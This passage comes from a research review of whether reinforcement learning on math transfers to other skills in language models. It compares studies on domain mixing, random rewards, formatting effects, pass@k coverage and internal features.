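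This evidence is weaker than the test scores. The alignments were all close to zero, mostly within 0.15 on a scale from −1 to 1, and they came from a model training on all six domains at once. They would also predict that math training slightly harms coding, but most direct tests have found a benefit.

The two rankings can both be right because they compare math with different training domains. Training on tables may prepare a model for simulation better than math does, while math prepares it for general-knowledge questions better than SQL does. But the studies disagree on how easily math itself improves. In Guru, math improved readily after training on other domains. Zhu and colleagues found it the hardest domain to improve, and SQL training lowered its guaranteed score to 4.0 points below the base model's accuracy. Adding back the 2.4 points subtracted to get the guaranteed score leaves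 a measured loss of about 1.6 points.

### Mixing math with other domains

A developer can avoid relying on transfer by training on several domains together. In Cheng and colleagues' experiment, a model trained on all six domains matched or beat the single-domain models on their own tasks, so the domains interfered little with one another. The result doesn't show that mixing domains makes the same amount of data more useful, because the combined model trained on 18,000 problems and each single-domain model on 3,000.

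The GLM-V Team also kept the amount of data from each domain the same in the separate and mixed runs. Mixed training gave the best results on science and math problems, text and charts, and general image questions, but brought no additional benefit in locating objects or controlling screens.

Li and colleagues found a clearer downside. The table compares the base model's average scores after training on one domain and after training on all three. The last coding score is calculated from their published averages.

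| Domain tested | Before training | Trained on that domain only | Trained on all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Math | 22.5 | 47.5 | 49.8 |
| Code | 67.5 | 74.0 | 73.6 |
| Puzzles | 9.1 | 62.0 | 49.7 |

Mixing domains in training barely lowered scores in math and code but lowered puzzle scores by 12 points. Leaving out a domain could cause a larger drop. A model trained on math and puzzles without code scored 44.9 in coding, 22.6 points lower than before this training.

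Yang and colleagues tested how much of the training mixture should be math and when the math should come. Compared with sampling all six domains equally throughout, training on math first and the other domains afterward raised average accuracy by only 0.2 points for Qwen3-1.7B and 0.5 for Llama-3.2-3B. A schedule that favored domains with more widely useful updates raised it by about 2.1 points for both models. MATH-500 scores also rose under this schedule, from 59.6 to 60.1 for Qwen and from 41.9 to 46.9 for Llama, even though it sampled math less than any other domain.

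## Does math training teach a general skill or bring out abilities the model already had?

In the models studied so far, math training mostly brings out abilities they already had. Training on ordinary chat requests raises math and coding scores about as much as training on math does, and some models get better at math even when the rewards are random. Better answer formatting accounts for part of the remaining gains. RL can probably also build new abilities, but there is little evidence that math training builds ones that carry over to other subjects.

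### Three explanations and their predictions

Suppose a model gets better at coding after RL on math. It may have learned to finish its answers and lay them out so that the grading program can read them. It may have become more reliable at using coding ability it already had, which researchers call elicitation. Or it may have learned something new and general, such as checking each step, that helps in both subjects. These explanations make different predictions:

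| Explanation | What training should work? | Where should scores rise? | Could the starting model succeed with many attempts? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better format | Anything that rewards complete, readable answers | Wherever the starting model's answers were often unreadable | Yes, unless it almost never uses the right format |
| Elicitation | Many kinds | Subjects well covered in pretraining | Yes |
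| New general skill | Math or similar reasoning problems | Many subjects and many starting models | Not on some problems |

A single gain can have all three causes, and its apparent size depends on how researchers test the starting model. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that a model whose reasoning has improved should at least beat the starting model when that model is given a good prompt with worked examples, which requires no training. Few studies make that comparison, and it could change their results greatly. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, measured Qwen3-4B-Base at 26.0 on MATH-500 before math RL and 77.0 after. Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, measured the same base model at 71.6 before and 79.8 after. The two papers report similar final scores but gains of 51 and 8 points, respectively.

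The same thing happened with the planning test ACPBench, where Huan and colleagues' RL run gained about 55 points. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026; not the group that built Guru) trained the same model on nearly the same math problems, and its score rose from 54.3 to 66.1, a gain of only about 12 points. The higher starting score is further evidence that most of the 55 points came from fixing the format of the model's answers.

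### Most of the gain does not need math

Yin and colleagues tested whether math itself matters by varying the prompts and the reward separately. Each run trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 5,000 prompts, each used 15 times. The math prompts were competition problems, and the chat prompts were ordinary requests, such as help with planning a school science project. Either an answer checker or a preference model scored the responses. The preference model, trained on human choices between answers, rates a whole response without comparing it to a correct answer.

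| Test | Start | Math prompts, answer checker | Math prompts, preference model | Chat prompts, preference model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 71.6 | 79.8 | 78.8 | 79.2 |
| AIME 2024–2026 | 7.7 | 14.3 | 12.5 | 11.7 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 43.4 | 43.4 | 49.0 | 49.0 |
| HumanEval (coding) | 58.5 | 82.9 | 81.1 | 82.3 |
| MBPP (coding) | 44.1 | 61.1 | 57.6 | 56.4 |
| AlpacaEval 2 (conversation) | 4.3 | 29.9 | 34.3 | 61.2 |

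Chat training nearly matched math training on MATH-500 and HumanEval, although only 4.4% of the chat prompts were about math. Training on just 1,000 chat prompts raised the MATH-500 score to 76.4 and the HumanEval score to 83.5. Math training had its clearest advantage on AIME, the hardest math test, where it led by 2.6 points. That lead is not much larger than the 1.5-point difference between two runs of another setup that differed only in their random seed.

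*When Domains Interact* (2026) describes a similar result with automatic checking. Qwen3-4B-Base gained about 20 points on MATH-500 whether it trained on math, science, logic or puzzles, but its logic and puzzle scores rose mainly when it trained on those tasks. The Guru experiments had shown much the same pattern, which fits the view that training brings out abilities the model already had.

However, chat training does provide some information about correctness. Yin and colleagues point out that a good preference model probably favors correct reasoning. Also, about a quarter of the chat prompts were about technology and computing, which makes the coding gain less surprising.

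Transfer in the other direction, from math to chat, was weaker. On AlpacaEval 2, where an AI judge compares the model's answers with GPT-4 Turbo's, the model trained on math with an answer checker scored less than half as high as the one trained on chat. Math training still improved conversation a lot, partly because fewer answers ran into the length limit. On Arena-Hard, another conversation test, the share that did fell from 25.6% before training to 3.2% after.

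Better formatting explains little of the gain on MATH-500 in this experiment. Yin and colleagues sorted the wrong answers and found that math training cut reasoning errors from 26.6% of all answers to 19.6%. The share of answers with sound reasoning but a badly formatted result fell only from 1.8% to 0.6%. But the researchers counted answers that endlessly repeated text or restated the question as reasoning errors, so some of the improvement may still come from learning to complete an answer.

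Format clearly matters more in coding. The HumanEval score dropped from 58.5 to 7.3 after one pass through the math problems, then rose to 81.1 by the fifth. A model is unlikely to lose its programming ability and regain it from math problems, and Yin and colleagues attribute the early scores mostly to how quickly each run learned the response format. The larger Qwen3-8B-Base started at only 32.9 on HumanEval, far below the smaller model, and reached 87.2 after math training. Much of that 54-point gain probably also came from learning the response format.

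### Gains from random rewards

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on math problems and gave each answer a reward of 1 or 0 at random, with equal probability. The model's MATH-500 score rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points when they rewarded correct answers. It rose by 24.1 points when they rewarded only answers that matched a wrong label. Since neither the random reward nor the wrong-label reward could teach correct mathematics, the model must already have had much of the ability it needed.

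The model often wrote Python code as part of its reasoning, even though it couldn't run the code. Before training, 60.9% of its answers with code were right, compared with 28.0% of those without. Training with random rewards raised the share of answers with code from 65% to over 90%.

Shao and colleagues attribute this to GRPO's cap on how much an update can gain from changing a token's probability. If the cap is 20%, a token with a probability of 1% reaches it at 1.2%, but a token that starts at 90% can't reach it because probabilities stop at 100%. Random updates can therefore strengthen whatever the model already does often, which for this model included a useful habit. Llama and OLMo models, from other developers, usually improved little or got worse with the same rewards.

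Other researchers dispute this account. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of work on faulty rewards, describes evidence that Qwen had seen the test. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct the rest 54.6% of the time, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that the training makes Qwen retrieve stored answers instead of reasoning. That would also be elicitation, but retrieving stored math answers couldn't help with law or planning. This explanation fits the weaker results on AIME 2025, whose questions are newer than the models. The rewards that didn't use correct answers changed Qwen's score on that test by between −0.4 and +4.5 points. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) disputes both the cap and the memorization explanations and gives more weight to how strong the model already is.

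Memorization can't fully explain the gains from random rewards, because Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, found such gains on newly generated arithmetic problems. They tested versions of OLMo-2-7B saved at different points in its training. The version from the end of the main pretraining stage solved 2.5% of the problems. RL with correct rewards added 79.5 points on average, and random rewards added 4.3. After a little more training on selected higher-quality text, the model started at 13.5%, and random rewards added 26.8 points on average. Only four of eight runs produced that gain, and random rewards lowered the average score of some later versions.

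In another experiment, Mao and colleagues trained two versions of the model on the same answers and the same random rewards. The later version gained 13.7 points on average and the earlier one 2.9, so the difference must come from the model being trained. Models with the same starting score can also differ in how much they improve. Two versions that both started at 3.5% reached 8.5% and 55% in their best runs with correct rewards.

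These gains show that a large improvement after RL is weak evidence that the reward taught the model something, particularly for Qwen. They don't measure transfer, because the models were both trained and tested on math.

### Can math training extend what a model can solve?

If training only makes existing abilities more reliable, the starting model should catch up when it gets enough attempts. This happened on AIME with Guru's 7-billion-parameter model, where the pass@k curves for the starting and trained models crossed at 64 attempts. The 32-billion-parameter curves never crossed. On Zebra Puzzles, training raised the share of problems solved even with many attempts, and the larger model kept improving throughout the tested range.

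The Zebra result looks like a new ability, but Guru's training data included logic puzzles, so the result is weak evidence about transfer from math. Repeated failure also doesn't prove that a model lacks the ability. The starting models seldom produced a readable Zebra grid, and a model that almost always uses the wrong format will fail no matter how many attempts it gets.

Controlled tasks provide better evidence that RL can create abilities. In *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025), models first learned component skills separately, then learned to combine them through RL. They stayed well ahead of their starting versions even at 512 attempts. When the starting model had memorized the combined task, RL mainly made it produce its existing solutions more often. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) also argues that RL can build new combinations from simpler skills. Math training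 could produce a general skill this way, but these experiments tested models on the same combination they were trained on.

Cheng, Huang and colleagues tested whether math RL expands the set of problems a model can solve, giving each model 1,024 attempts per problem. On BoxNet, a reasoning task outside the training data, Qwen3-14B-Base solved 34% of the problems at least once before math RL and 51% after. Gemma-3-12B-IT, an instruction-tuned model from Google, went from 16% to 30%, even though its success rate on a single attempt (pass@1) fell from 9.1% to 7.3%. This is the best evidence here that math training can help a model solve problems in another domain that it couldn't solve before. The training may still have brought out abilities the models already had, because a solution with a one-in-10,000 chance before training will usually be missing from 1,024 attempts.

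On math, with 1,024 attempts per problem, Qwen's coverage fell from 27 to 25 of the 30 problems on AIME 2024 and rose from 23 to 25 on AIME 2025. Four problems switched between solved and unsolved, and three of those switches depended on one to three correct answers out of 1,024, so these differences could easily be due to chance.

### The same math problems, two different models

If math training teaches a new general skill, most models that learn it should improve in other domains. But in Cheng, Huang and colleagues' experiment with Qwen and Gemma, the same math training raised one model's score and lowered the other's on eight of the 14 tests outside math, though a few of the changes were tiny.

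| Test | Qwen3-14B-Base, before → after | Gemma-3-12B-IT, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 75.5 → 87.4 | 80.9 → 82.9 |
| LiveCodeBench (coding) | 29.4 → 35.3 | 30.5 → 30.8 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 42.4 → 47.3 | 38.1 → 35.9 |
| ACPBench (planning) | 54.3 → 66.1 | 69.3 → 65.0 |
| ToolUse (calling software tools) | 30.9 → 22.7 | 43.3 → 52.6 |
| MC-TACO (common sense about time) | 50.0 → 63.5 | 76.5 → 68.1 |
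| CoQA (questions in a conversation) | 11.8 → 53.6 | 52.3 → 78.6 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 66.2 → 59.6 | 69.3 → 68.1 |

Both models improved greatly on CoQA. On the other 13 tests, Qwen's scores rose by about 0.5 points on average, while Gemma's fell by about 1.1. Gemma gained only 2 points on MATH-500, so it may have had little new ability to transfer.

Some of the losses came from changes in behavior. On one ToolUse question, Qwen made the one correct tool call before math training. After training, it made the same call but then invented further interaction and repeated the call, so the grader marked the response wrong.

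To see how training had changed Qwen's reasoning, the researchers gave the starting and trained models 240 math, science and coding questions and collected 16 answers per question from each model. Another language model labeled the main strategy in each answer. Training reduced the average number of different strategies per question from 3.24 to 2.66, but 12.7% of the trained model's answers used a strategy that the starting model hadn't used in its 16 answers to that question.

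Those strategies weren't necessarily new to the model. A strategy that the starting model uses 5% of the time has a 44% chance of not appearing in any of 16 answers. On one coding question, 11 of the trained model's answers used binary search and none of the starting model's did. But the starting model had used binary search in half its answers to a different question, so it could already use the method, and training changed when it did.

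### How a change of strategy can help one task and hurt another

Cheng, Huang and colleagues proved a theorem about this process in a simplified model that first picks a strategy and then carries it out. RL on math favors strategies that work on the training problems. On a new task, the trained model chooses among the favored strategies in the same proportions as before. If it carries out every strategy perfectly, then:

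chance of success after training = (starting probability of the favored strategies that work on the new task) ÷ (starting probability of all favored strategies)

Suppose the starting model picks strategies A, B and C with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and training keeps only A and B. Their combined probability is 0.8, so A rises to 0.5 ÷ 0.8 = 0.625 and B to 0.3 ÷ 0.8 = 0.375. The model now solves a task that needs B 37.5% of the time, up from 30%, but its success rate on a task that needs C falls from 20% to zero. Training has not added any strategies or made the model better at carrying out the ones it had.

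With the same numbers, pass@1 can rise while pass@k falls. On a hypothetical test where nine in ten questions need A and the rest need C, training raises pass@1 from 47% to about 56%. But with 16 attempts per question, the starting model solves nearly every question, while the trained model solves only the 90% that need A.

The proof relies on strong assumptions. The set of strategies is fixed, so the theory doesn't cover a model that invents a new one. The proof also assumes that the training problems share none of the features the model uses to choose a strategy, and that the model can learn to answer all of them correctly. It further assumes that training runs to its limit with almost no penalty for drifting from the starting model. A real run stops earlier, so C would probably become rare instead of disappearing.

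Which strategies survive depends on how closely each training problem resembles the new task, and nobody can yet measure this resemblance reliably in a large model. Researchers can therefore use the theory to explain either a gain or a loss after the fact, but they can't yet use it to predict whether math training will help in a field such as contract law.

### Changes inside the model

Shi and colleagues looked for the source of transfer in models' internal activity. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base and Qwen2.5-7B on math, then used a sparse crosscoder to break the activity of the starting and trained models into a shared set of features. RL mostly changed the strength of features the starting model already had, while SFT added many features specific to the trained model. This fits Huan and colleagues' finding that RL changes a model less than SFT does.

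They then selected questions outside math that the starting model got wrong and the RL model got right. On these questions, which came from five tests, 50 features in the smaller model and 16 in the larger one were consistently more active after RL. Switching these features off made the RL models get 14% to 46% of the selected questions wrong. Turning the features up in the starting models, with no further training, made those models answer 12.5% to 56% of the questions correctly.

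This supports elicitation, since the starting models could answer many of these questions without learning anything more. But the way the questions were selected may exaggerate the effects. The RL model had answered every selected question correctly and the starting model had answered every one incorrectly, so any disturbance could only lower the RL model's score and raise the starting model's. The main results don't include a comparison with randomly chosen features.

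The features may also control how a model answers. Qwen3-4B-Base started at 20.1 on CommonsenseQA, where guessing among five options gives 20, and reached 50.5 after math RL. Qwen2.5-7B fell slightly, from 77.6 to 76.1. If math had taught a general skill for such questions, the second model would probably have improved too.

### Does the starting model explain the conflicting results?

Many of the largest gains outside math began from raw base models, and many of the small or negative results began from models that already had further training. The pattern appears in several studies that trained both kinds of model on the same math problems:

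| Study | Test | Raw base model, before → after | Tuned model, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yin and colleagues | HumanEval | Qwen3-4B-Base: 58.5 → 82.9 | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct: 54.9 → 56.7 |
| Cheng, Huang and colleagues | GPQA-Diamond | Qwen3-14B-Base: 42.4 → 47.3 | Gemma-3-12B-IT: 38.1 → 35.9 |
| Li and colleagues | Zebra Puzzle | Qwen2.5-7B: 0.3 → 21.5 | Instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-7B: 31.5 → 29.7 |

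A plausible explanation is that earlier training had already fixed the tuned models' answer format and brought out much of their ability, leaving less for math RL to add. This would also help explain why Hu and colleagues, who excluded models trained directly from a raw base model, found so little transfer. But the explanation is an inference from separate experiments, and the models in the first two rows of the table also differ in family, size and training data. Only Li and colleagues compared two versions of the same model.

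Mao and colleagues' experiments support part of the explanation, because they held the model's architecture and size fixed and still found large differences between starting points. But more training made their model more responsive to RL, at least up to a point. Responsiveness may therefore rise with training and then fall. A model needs enough knowledge for RL to bring out, but once earlier training has brought it out, another round of math training has less left to add.

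There are exceptions. Li and colleagues' instruction-tuned model gained 15 points on Knights and Knaves after math training, and Gemma gained 9 points on ToolUse. A fairer test would start with copies of one base model, briefly train some of them only on answer format, and then train all of them on the same math problems. If the gains outside math mostly disappeared in the copies trained on format first, formatting would be the main cause. Any remaining gains could still come from elicitation, so the test would also need a comparison with training on chat or another subject.
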